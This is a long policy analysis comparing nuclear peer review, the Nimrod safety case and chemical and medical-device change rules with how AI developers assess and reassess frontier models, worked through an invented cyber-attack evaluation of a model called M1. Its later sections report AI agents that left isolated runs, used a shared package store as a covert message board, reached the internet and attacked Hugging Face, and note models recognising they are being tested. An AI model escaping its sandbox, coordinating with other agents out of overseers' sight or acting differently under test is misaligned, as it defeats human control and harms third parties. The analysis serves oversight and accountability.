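The reviewers spend about a working week on the documents before they visit the plant. There, they read a sample of the analysts' work for each requirement and decide which capability category it has reached. They also walk through the plant, question the analysts, and examine the results of extra calculations. The NRC wants them to compare the results with those for similar plants, because this can reveal an implausible total even when every step looks correct.

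A newly developed method gets a separate review that goes beyond sampling. If a finding from that review stays open, the operator may not use the method to support a licensing request unless the NRC accepts the method. AI developers have no comparable rule, although many of their tests are too new to be accepted practice.

The reviewers record each problem as either a finding, which the operator must address, or a suggestion, which it may decline. Their report identifies the requirements the PRA doesn't meet and assesses how much each shortfall matters. The operator can comment on a draft.

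An operator can use the PRA while some findings are still open, but for each decision it must evaluate how those findings affect the result, make any necessary changes and document its reasons. To close a finding, it can have an independent team confirm that the repair works. If the repair needs a new peer review, the reviewers recheck the whole group of related requirements, so that a narrow repair doesn't hide a wider problem.

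According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) account of earlier practice, some operators closing out review findings did not fully explain the finding, answered only part of it, or just noted that they disagreed with the reviewers. NRC staff therefore set out what they expected of the closure process, the team and the documentation.

The NRC and industry still disagreed over which edition of the standard teams could use to close findings. *Summary of July 19, 2019, Public Meeting with Nuclear Energy Institute* (Miller, 2019) reports that NRC staff had seen teams use older editions, and that industry representatives replied that the guidance allowed this. The staff answered that operators relying on older editions would have to give the NRC additional justification, since a repair that satisfies an old edition may not satisfy the current one.

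All this allows the NRC to do a narrower review when the operator later asks for approval, though its staff may still observe a closure review or audit the resulting report.

Suppose M1's developer brings in four outside specialists when testing ends on 15 May. A week of reading and a site visit would fit into the 25 days before release, provided the developer already has its self-assessment ready. The reviewers might report these findings:

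| Finding | Possible effect on the estimate of 3.0 events per year | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer excluded run 38 after seeing it succeed | 3.4 | Both results in the summary, with the reason for the exclusion |
| 11 failed runs stopped at the token limit | Up to 8.5 | Reruns of the 11 tasks with at least 30 million tokens |
| The released model differs from the tested one | Unknown | A sample of tasks on checkpoint M1-c46 with the release tools |
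| Nobody tested people using M1 | Unknown | A trial with human participants |

The developer could deal with run 38 in an afternoon and with the token limit in days. It probably couldn't recruit and test a new group of people before 9 June, so that finding would stay open. An open finding need not block the release, but the executive who decides should see it and the reviewers' view of its importance.

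### Checking a record that nobody can publish in full

Some parts of M1's record, such as the transcripts of its six successful runs, would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and other parts are trade secrets. The developer can still show different readers different amounts of the record.

| Version | Contents for M1 | What its reader can verify | What its reader cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Scenario, results, key assumptions and a list of what the developer withheld | Whether the arithmetic and the reasoning hold together | Whether M1 really succeeded in 6 of 40 runs |
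| Regulator's file | The same, plus the configuration record, exclusions, sensitivity results, and review findings with responses | Whether the conclusion takes account of all reported results, and whether the developer answered the reviewers | Whether the transcripts support the scores, unless the regulator asks for them |
| Complete archive | The same, plus all 45 transcripts, the scoring code and the notes made at the time | The scores and the reasons for exclusions | Whether the developer ran other tests and never logged them |
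| Signed third-party statement | What an outside reviewer examined in the archive, and what the reviewer concluded | Who checked the withheld parts, and what they say they found | Whether the reviewer was careful |

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) proposes that when details are too sensitive to publish, an outside party who has seen them should attest to them. The signed statement gives the public some indirect access to the archive.

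A reviewer's statement is useful only if it is specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "We examined M1's cyber evaluation and found it sound." In a better statement, the reviewer would report that they read all 45 transcripts between 1 and 3 June, agreed with the developer's treatment of 44, and thought run 38 should count. They would also disclose that they did not rerun any tests, that the developer paid for the work, and that the developer could remove dangerous details but not change the conclusions. If the statement also includes a hash of the archive, an investigator can later confirm that nobody has altered the files.

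The number of transcripts matters as well. Suppose the developer had wrongly scored 3 of the 34 failed runs. A reviewer who read 10 of the 34 at random would miss all three errors about a third of the time:

(24/34) × (23/33) × (22/32) ≈ 0.34

A reviewer can read everything from M1's test, but not from an assessment with 50,000 transcripts. For an assessment that large, the statement should include the size of the reviewed sample and who selected it.

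Readers also need to know whether the reviewer checked facts or only judged an argument. A forum post, *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, argues that these tasks require different skills and that outsiders should probably generate only a small share of the relevant facts. If that is right, most reviewers' statements will rely on facts the company supplied, and reviewers should specify which ones they accepted without checking.

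Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding material than AI developers sometimes suggest. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells reactor companies that trade secrecy doesn't justify refusing reviewers the information they need. A company can let reviewers see such material only during the site visit or only on dedicated computers. If it refuses to show the material at all, the reviewers may be unable to assess that part of the probabilistic risk assessment.

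AI evaluators also need confidentiality, because a developer that saw an evaluator's private test questions could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting the private information of both developers and evaluators.

### What outside AI reviewers have seen, and what it changed

Developers still run most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

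*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Readers seldom learn how much these limits affected the evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and it cites analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting.

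Companies also decide for themselves when to invite outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as a source of additional evidence. By contrast, a nuclear operator that follows the standard must undergo peer review even if it considers its own evidence sufficient.

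Outside reviewers have nevertheless changed some assessments. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it showed METR, SecureBio and an academic a draft of its safety study and unpublished details of its methods. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. The card also covers recommendations OpenAI did not adopt. This comes close to the nuclear practice, except that OpenAI judged for itself whether it had dealt with each point.

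AISI has had deeper technical access. In a September 2025 account of their work together, OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models that don't refuse requests, along with unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to improve the safeguards. The public can't verify most of this account.

METR's reviews of risk reports focus on the developer's reasoning. Its published objections to Anthropic's February 2026 report gave readers reason to doubt that the risk from automated research was "very low". But unlike a nuclear operator, Anthropic didn't have to record how it had resolved each objection.

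*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and recommends embedded evaluators, who have roughly an employee's access to the developer's systems, staff and documents and typically work in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026, and it later investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An evaluator testing the finished model from outside could not have discovered this.

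In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The value of these promises depends largely on whether the evaluators may publish what they find and whether the companies have to answer them.

The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will check, among other things, whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass even if its tests were poor.

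California's SB 53 does not require an audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the act relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. They add that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. AB 1405, a state bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public registry of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. A registry would help readers identify who signed a statement, but it wouldn't show how carefully the auditor had worked.

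### Whether companies act on the findings

A good review achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for evidence of what companies did after outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings from them.

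Researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. For the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

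Governments did not do much better. Forty of the 211 findings had some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Silence is sometimes reasonable, since a detailed description of a repaired safeguard could help someone attack it. The study covers only published findings, so it leaves out problems that evaluators reported to a company privately.

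But outsiders can't tell an unannounced repair from no repair, which is a serious problem in itself. If AI developers logged how they resolved each finding, as US chemical employers must for hazard recommendations, a regulator could count how many of the 154 findings had led to a repair. The Belfer Center study likewise concludes that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in other industries, could make companies' responses more consistent.

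### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of safety paperwork argue that a company can write all these documents, pay for an independent review, and still miss the danger. Their best evidence is the case of a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident for the British government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. The risk came from the aircraft's design and from modifications made many years earlier.

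The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the responsible team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that if they had prepared it with proper care, it would have identified the fire risk and the accident would not have happened.

Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They saw their task as documenting its safety, so they had little reason to search for evidence that it was unsafe. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but presented the work to the ministry as complete without making the extent of this clear. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on inadequate grounds. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports.

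Anyone who had read those reports and counted the unresolved hazards could have seen that the analysis was unfinished. The Nimrod's safety case therefore supports the critics on one important point, that unread documents can be worse than none because decision-makers relax when they believe someone has checked. But most of these failures can be fixed fairly directly.

| What failed on the Nimrod | Review practice that answers it |
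|---|---|
| The analysts assumed the aircraft was safe | The developer states in advance what evidence would change its conclusion, and reviewers look for that evidence |
| The ministry did not learn how much work was unfinished | The summary gives the number of open findings and the importance of each |
| The ministry's team dealt with hazards on an inadequate basis | An independent team confirms that each repair works before the finding is closed |
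| The independent adviser had not read the reports | The reviewer signs a list of what they read, what they tested and what they took on trust |

The assumption of safety is the hardest problem to remedy, because a procedure can't make people curious. AI developers risk making this assumption whenever they argue that a new model is acceptable because earlier ones caused little harm. Hiring at least one reviewer who doubts the conclusion would help more than adding another form.

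A nuclear peer reviewer can also work through hundreds of requirements, find each one met, and never ask whether the whole result makes sense. An NRC commenter wrote "This reads fine – but is not done" next to a page of the 2018 draft about operators' self-assessments.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by people who know the system. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the danger. A short argument can accompany a large archive if each claim in it cites its evidence. M1's executive could then read five pages and have a reviewer check any sentence in them.

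### Signs that a record was written to be filed

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. If several appear together, a reviewer should question the people who did the work instead of continuing to check the format.

- The reasons for the release decision carry a later date than the decision.
- The record mentions no failed tests, excluded runs or disagreements among staff.
- The sensitivity studies vary only assumptions that barely affect the result.
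- The conclusion repeats the previous model's almost word for word, although the new model has different tools.
- The developer closed findings with "noted" or "we disagree" and attached no evidence.
- The outside reviewer's statement doesn't say which documents the reviewer read.
- The people who ran the tests don't recognise the description of their own work.
- Nobody can name anything that the company changed because of the assessment.

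## Deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment

The outside reviewers of M1 checked a record that describes one version of the model. The developer will soon train that version further, connect new tools to it or change a setting. A full assessment after every change could take longer than the time between changes, but without any new assessment, customers would soon be using a model that nobody had tested. Other industries face the same problem, though their changes come more slowly, and they have four main ways to decide whether an old analysis still holds.

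### Maintaining or upgrading a nuclear risk assessment

According to the NRC, a plant's calculated risk changes over time because operating data can change the estimated failure rates, staff can alter the plant or the way they run it, and analysts can adopt better methods. The operator therefore has to monitor the inputs to its PRA, control the versions of its computer codes, and identify when new information or a new method calls for an update.

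The next step depends on whether the change is PRA maintenance or a PRA upgrade. It is an upgrade if the analysts:

- use a method that the plant's peer-reviewed PRA did not use before
- apply a familiar method in a different context
- use a familiar method in a way that brings new requirements of the ASME/ANS standard into play, for example by aiming for a higher capability category.

Any change that is not an upgrade is maintenance. An upgrade needs a peer review, limited to what changed, before the operator relies on it for a decision. Maintenance needs no peer review because reviewers have already examined the methods and the analysts have shown that they can apply them.

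How much a change affects the result doesn't determine whether it is maintenance or an upgrade. If new data raise the failure rate of the invented plant's generators from 1% to 2%, the core-damage frequency doubles, but the change is still maintenance. If the analysts switch to a new model of human error, they have upgraded the PRA and need reviewers, even if the new model gives the same answer as the old one. Upgrades need review because analysts are most likely to make mistakes with methods they haven't used before.

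The operator also has to consider the cumulative effect of changes between periodic updates. Suppose the invented plant has three changes pending, each of which would raise its core-damage frequency by 30%. Any one of them would take the frequency from 0.00005 to 0.000065 per year, well under a limit of 0.0001. All three together would exceed it:

0.00005 per year × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 0.00011 per year

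For M1, running the same network test on a new checkpoint would be maintenance, while adding a trial of people who use M1 would be an upgrade. The analogy is imperfect because maintenance assumes the old method still works on the changed system. Generators don't recognise tests, but M1 wrote in 9 of its 40 scored runs that it might be in an exercise. If a later version wrote this in 30 runs, the test might no longer measure the same thing, and the developer should treat the rerun as an upgrade.

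### Changes a plant may make without approval

Nuclear operators make many changes to their plants without asking the NRC first. The conditions are in 10 CFR 50.59, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may go ahead if the change doesn't require new technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

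- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation in the plant's safety analysis.

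An operator that decides it needs no licence amendment must write down why. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every 24 months. Inspectors can therefore check decisions not to ask for approval. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a dated note after every update explaining why the old assessment still applied.

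The regulation doesn't define "minimal". In 1999, NRC staff proposed that an increase in an accident's consequences could count as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline. The agency's advisers said the figure wasn't sufficiently justified, even though staff and industry agreed on it, and asked how the NRC would manage incremental changes.

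A series of minimal changes can use up most of the gap between the calculated value and the guideline. Suppose the guideline is 100 units and the calculated value is 50. The first change may add 5 units, or 10% of the gap. That leaves a gap of 45, so the second may add 4.5. After ten such changes the value is about 83 (100 − 50 × 0.9¹⁰), and the operator has used up 65% of the original gap even though every change was minimal.

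The regulation allows this drift because the safety report counts as including earlier changes, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as already modified. But the steps get smaller as the value approaches the guideline, and they can never cross it. A rule with only the condition "less than double the last version" does not limit the total drift in this way.

The NRC has recently endorsed, with clarifications, a more numerical industry method that uses risk information to evaluate changes. Its guidance, available since 11 June, applies to plants that use two particular industry guides to build their safety analysis (Federal Register, 2026).

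The criterion on new types of accident would be especially useful for AI. A trigger based on M1's score on the network test would miss an update that left the score unchanged but let the model do something scenario M1-S1 doesn't cover, such as placing its own orders with suppliers.

### The chemical industry's factor of two

US chemical plants have a numerical trigger for revising their estimates of how far a release could travel. EPA's *When to Revise OCA*, updated in April 2026, explains the duty in 40 CFR 68.36. The operator must review these estimates at least every five years. If a change at the site could reasonably be expected to double or halve the distance a worst-case release would reach, the operator must finish a revised analysis within six months of the change and submit a new risk management plan.

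The trigger depends on the result of a change, so a plant can store much more of a substance without setting it off. The EPA says that for most substances the quantity released would have to change by more than a factor of five to double or halve the distance. Suppose the distance follows a simple power law and exactly doubles when the quantity increases fivefold. A plant that quadruples its largest tank would then increase the distance by a factor of about 1.8, so it could wait for the five-year review. But the area within that distance would grow by a factor of about 3.3, as would the number of people at risk if they were spread evenly around the site. Whether a factor of two is strict or lenient therefore depends on what the analyst measures.

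If the same plant later quadruples the tank's size again, the distance rises by another factor of 1.8, to about 3.3 times the original. The second change clearly calls for a revision if the plant compares the new distance with the one in the existing analysis, but not if it compares it only with the distance after the first change.

The six-month deadline would be too long for AI. A chemical plant may run for decades, so six months with an outdated analysis is a small part of its life, but six months could be most of the time an AI model spends as its developer's leading product.

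### Approving future changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to AI-enabled medical devices in advance, a method designed for software that keeps changing. The manufacturer describes its future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

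The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the changes must be specific, limited, verifiable and within the device's intended use. The plan also states how often updates may occur and whether they happen automatically. If a change isn't in the plan, or fails the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer needs a new submission.

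The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in a 2022 law. Many manufacturers get permission to sell a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the 2025 edition replaced, explains that if the existing device has changed under a plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This prevents a series of small updates from gradually shifting the standard for new devices.

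A company that sells software for detecting tumours in scans can plan to retrain it on more scans and set in advance the minimum accuracy the retrained version must reach. The developer of M1 would find this harder, because a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use. Further training to improve M1's programming might also improve its ability to break into networks. The developer could still write acceptance criteria for the dangers it already tests for, but those criteria wouldn't cover an ability that nobody had thought to test.

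| Approach | Trigger | What the company must do | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA maintenance and upgrade | A new method, or an old one in a new context | Get a peer review of the changed part | The peer-reviewed PRA |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | More than a minimal increase in risk, a new type of accident, or another of the eight criteria | Get a licence amendment before the change | The safety report, including earlier changes |
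| 40 CFR 68.36 | The hazard distance could double or halve | Revise the analysis within six months | The distance in the existing analysis, on the natural reading |
| Predetermined change control plan | A change outside the plan, or one that fails its criteria | Make a new submission before the change | For later devices that claim equivalence, the version before changes under the plan |

### Triggers in the AI rules

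Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code, a company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. Examples include:

- one of the conditions under which the company said its justification would fail has come true
- the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer
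- people are using the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the original tests were misleading or out of date.

This list is broader than any of the industry triggers, covering changes in the model, its surroundings and the evidence about it. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed version. It needn't repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. The company also runs lighter tests at points it defines, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

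The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so two companies could treat the same improvement differently. A threshold would be easy to enforce, but companies could easily stay just below it. Companies could reduce the disagreement by writing down, before an update, how large a change in each test's results would count as material.

The Code also exempts a company from the six-monthly update if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, and there must be no known difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. The company must justify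 the comparison in its Model Report.

Two further conditions strengthen this route. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. Companies must also leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error. The Code doesn't specify how wide, and with small tests the width can determine whether a model qualifies.

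California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer of M1 could therefore use a doubling of risk, a new round of training or its own case-by-case judgement as the test. Publishing the test at least lets outsiders check whether the developer applied it.

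### Developers' own thresholds

Early company frameworks set numerical thresholds for new assessments. OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements.

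A compute threshold is practical because developers can predict, without testing the model, when they will cross it. But it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do. The range of thresholds, from twofold to sixfold, also suggests that nobody had good evidence for a particular figure.

Later frameworks rely more on judgement and fixed schedules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to significant changes in deployment, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, and to incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A developer can discover an unexpected gain only by testing for it, so the second condition works only if every update gets some testing. Anthropic now relies on system cards for individual releases and a risk report every three to six months.

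### Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 between June and September 2026. At that pace, a six-month reporting schedule is of little use, and even on a three-month schedule, several models could reach customers between reports. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on rules for assessing individual releases.

The version numbers are little help in deciding which rule applies. SB 53 requires a transparency report for both new models and substantial modifications of existing ones, so it does not matter which of the two Fable 5.1 is. Changes that keep the old name, such as a new round of training or a larger computing budget, are harder to judge. If a company considers such a change insubstantial, it does not have to publish anything under this rule.

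A developer can carry over an earlier judgement to a new model. Anthropic, for example, based its conclusion about Opus 5's misalignment risk on a comparison with Fable 5. This approach resembles the EU Code's argument for similarly safe models, and it is sensible as long as the earlier judgement is sound.

Three weeks later, disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic to raise its overall estimate from "very low" to "low". This affected Opus 5 even without a change to the model, because its rating depended on an earlier judgement that Anthropic had now revised. A trigger based only on model changes would have missed this, but the EU Code's trigger could catch it because it includes incidents with similar models and new doubts about the original tests.

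If a reference model loses its status as safe, the Code also gives the company six months to find another suitable reference or complete the assessment it had skipped. That is a long time for a company that can release five models in four months. A rise in the reference model's risk from "very low" to "low" wouldn't necessarily end its safe status, since a low risk may still be acceptable.

Carried-over results become harder to trace with each release. If a developer judges Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Opus 5, and judged Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, an error in the judgement about Fable 5 would affect all three models. For each conclusion, a system card should therefore state whether the developer repeated the test, carried the result over, or combined the two. It should also name the model that last received a full assessment.

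### How much a small change can matter

Some small changes have large effects. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 software, without altering the model's weights. No threshold for training compute, whether twofold or sixfold, would have triggered a new assessment. Larger token budgets had a similar effect in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, which are closer to a dangerous capability than ARC-AGI-3 is. Post-training is also a growing source of gains.

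Other changes make little difference. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before releasing the model's weights in 2025, and that version still didn't reach the company's "High" threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-3 at every level of reasoning effort when it used its provider's context management.

Scores can also be similar despite a real difference in capability. Astra scored close to the maximum, where a test can hardly distinguish one setting from another. OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied on the easier version of a virology test, but o3 did better on the harder one. To show that two versions are equally safe, a developer needs a test on which the newer one could have done noticeably better.

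The amount of engineering work behind a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on risk. It makes more sense to run a small test after every change that could plausibly matter and save the full assessment for changes that the small test flags. For M1, the small test is easy to run because the model works through the network test by itself. Another 40 runs need computing time and someone to read the transcripts, but no new participants.

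### Two updates to M1

Suppose M1's developer later trains two successors, M1.1 and M1.2. It runs each of them 40 times on the same test network as M1, with the same tools and the same limit of 2 million tokens. All the other figures in scenario M1-S1 stay the same. M1.1 reaches the server in 11 runs and M1.2 in 16:

M1.1: 1,000 per year × 0.10 × 0.275 × 0.20 = 5.5 events per year

M1.2: 1,000 per year × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 8.0 events per year

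| Model | Successes | Events per year | Ratio to the previous version | Ratio to M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 6 of 40 | 3.0 | – | – |
| M1.1 | 11 of 40 | 5.5 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| M1.2 | 16 of 40 | 8.0 | 1.45 | 2.67 |

Suppose the developer borrows the chemical industry's factor-of-two threshold. If it compares each model only with the one before, neither update needs a new assessment, even though the estimated number of severe attacks has risen from 3 to 8 a year. If it compares both updates with M1, the second one needs a new assessment.

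Comparing each version with the previous one would also make the trigger less sensitive as the model became more dangerous. After M1.2, the next version would have to succeed in at least 80% of its runs to set off the trigger. Once a version's success rate passed 50%, no successor could set it off, because doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

The developer should therefore compare each version with the last model that had a full assessment and an outside review, which here is M1. It has to keep M1's weights, the test network and the old agent software so that it can run M1 again. If it later raises the token limit, it has to retest M1 at the higher limit too. Otherwise it can't tell how much of a rise in the score comes from the new model and how much from the higher limit.

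Even with a fixed reference, small samples leave the ratios uncertain. The ratio of 1.83 for M1.1 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.75 to 4.5, so the true risk might be lower than M1's or more than four times as high. M1.2's ratio to M1 has an interval of about 1.2 to 6.1, which is good evidence that risk increased, but the increase could be more or less than a doubling.

Someone could object that M1.1 is below the trigger and the developer should simply apply its rule. But consider how often the rule would fail. Suppose M1's true success rate is 15% and a new version's is 30%, exactly double. The new version would need at least 12 successes in 40 runs to set off the trigger, and it would fall short about 44% of the time. A lower trigger catches more real increases, at the cost of more false alarms:

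| Successes in 40 runs that trigger a full assessment | Chance of missing a true doubling | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more (2.0 times M1's score) | 44% | 1% |
| 9 or more (1.5 times M1's score) | 11% | 14% |

The second rule is better for a dangerous-capability assessment. A false alarm creates some weeks of work for the developer, whereas a missed doubling could leave the public exposed to twice the risk without anyone knowing. Both error rates are somewhat too low because they were calculated as if M1's 15% were exact.

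A stricter rule would require a full assessment unless the whole interval for the ratio lies below 2. With 40 runs of each model, the new version would fail even if both had 6 successes, because the interval would reach 2.8. With 100 runs of each model and 15 successes each, the upper end would be about 1.9 and the new version would pass. This rule gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, since a small test would no longer count as evidence that nothing has changed.

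The developer also wrote a trigger into M1's record before it trained either update. The developer's conclusion about M1 would change if a larger comparison put the whole interval for the ratio of the model's success rate to that of people without AI above 1. M1.1 succeeded in 11 of 40 runs and the people in 2 of 40 attempts, a ratio of 5.5 with an approximate interval of 1.3 to 23. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

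The comparison is no larger than the original one, but its result is what the condition was meant to detect. The tests did not establish an increase over unaided attackers for M1, but they do for M1.1, even though M1.1 is below the factor-of-two trigger. A developer that looked only at the ratio between its own models would not notice that its published conclusion was no longer true.

The developer could put these rules in a change plan before it starts work on M1.1, as a device manufacturer would:

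| Part of the plan | Entry for M1 |
|---|---|
| Reference model | M1, until a later version has had a full assessment and an outside review |
| Test for every update | At least 40 runs on the network test, with M1 rerun if the software or limits have changed |
| Score that triggers a full assessment | 1.5 times M1's success rate or more |
| Other triggers | A condition in M1's record comes true, the model could cause a new type of harm, or a similar model is involved in a serious incident |
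| If nothing triggers one | A dated note with the scores, the results carried over, and the reason for not doing more |

M1.1 needs a full assessment under this plan because it fails on both its score and the condition in M1's record. The assessment can still reuse the incident data for 2023–2025 and the results of the 40 people without AI, if the test network remains unpublished. There are no results to reuse for people working with M1, and that missing trial is more urgent because M1.1 is more capable.

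## Documenting risk during training, before release

Under the change plan for M1, the developer tests each new version after its training finishes. By then the model may have worked through thousands of practice tasks with real tools, and the developer's own staff may have used it for weeks. If the model has caused harm in that time, a report written at release comes too late.

### Harm before release

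OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and used internally on a limited basis. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A model report based only on the old evaluations would have missed these failures.

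According to OpenAI's technical report, the model behind most of the activity in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A reporting duty that begins at release would therefore never have applied to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar gap, because it requires safeguards to deploy a model at the "High" threshold but requires them during development only at the "Critical" threshold.

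OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left other agents a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file it needed. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both behaviours in late May.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use broke the store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access. By 11 July, they were running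 commands on Hugging Face's servers.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore depend on OpenAI's account for the warning signs in May and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. With a record from before the training run, the investigators could have compared the two.

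### What an earlier record would have had to state

OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact route the agents took, because the agents exploited unknown flaws, but a developer can write down a boundary without knowing how a model might cross it.

| Entry before the run | Why it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Agents must not reach the internet or contact agents in other runs, and any breach stops the run | Staff saw both kinds of breach in late May |
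| A list of every service the agents share, and what they can write to it | Agents used the software store as a message board and as a way out |
| Tasks that may have no solution, and when an agent should give up | No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks |
| The person whom staff must tell about a breach | The leaders handling the outage in July did not understand what colleagues had seen in May |
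| The conditions for restarting | OpenAI repaired the store but resumed testing with agents that had learned to get around its controls |

Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI could have identified these tasks before the run, which would have given it a reason to watch what agents did when they got stuck.

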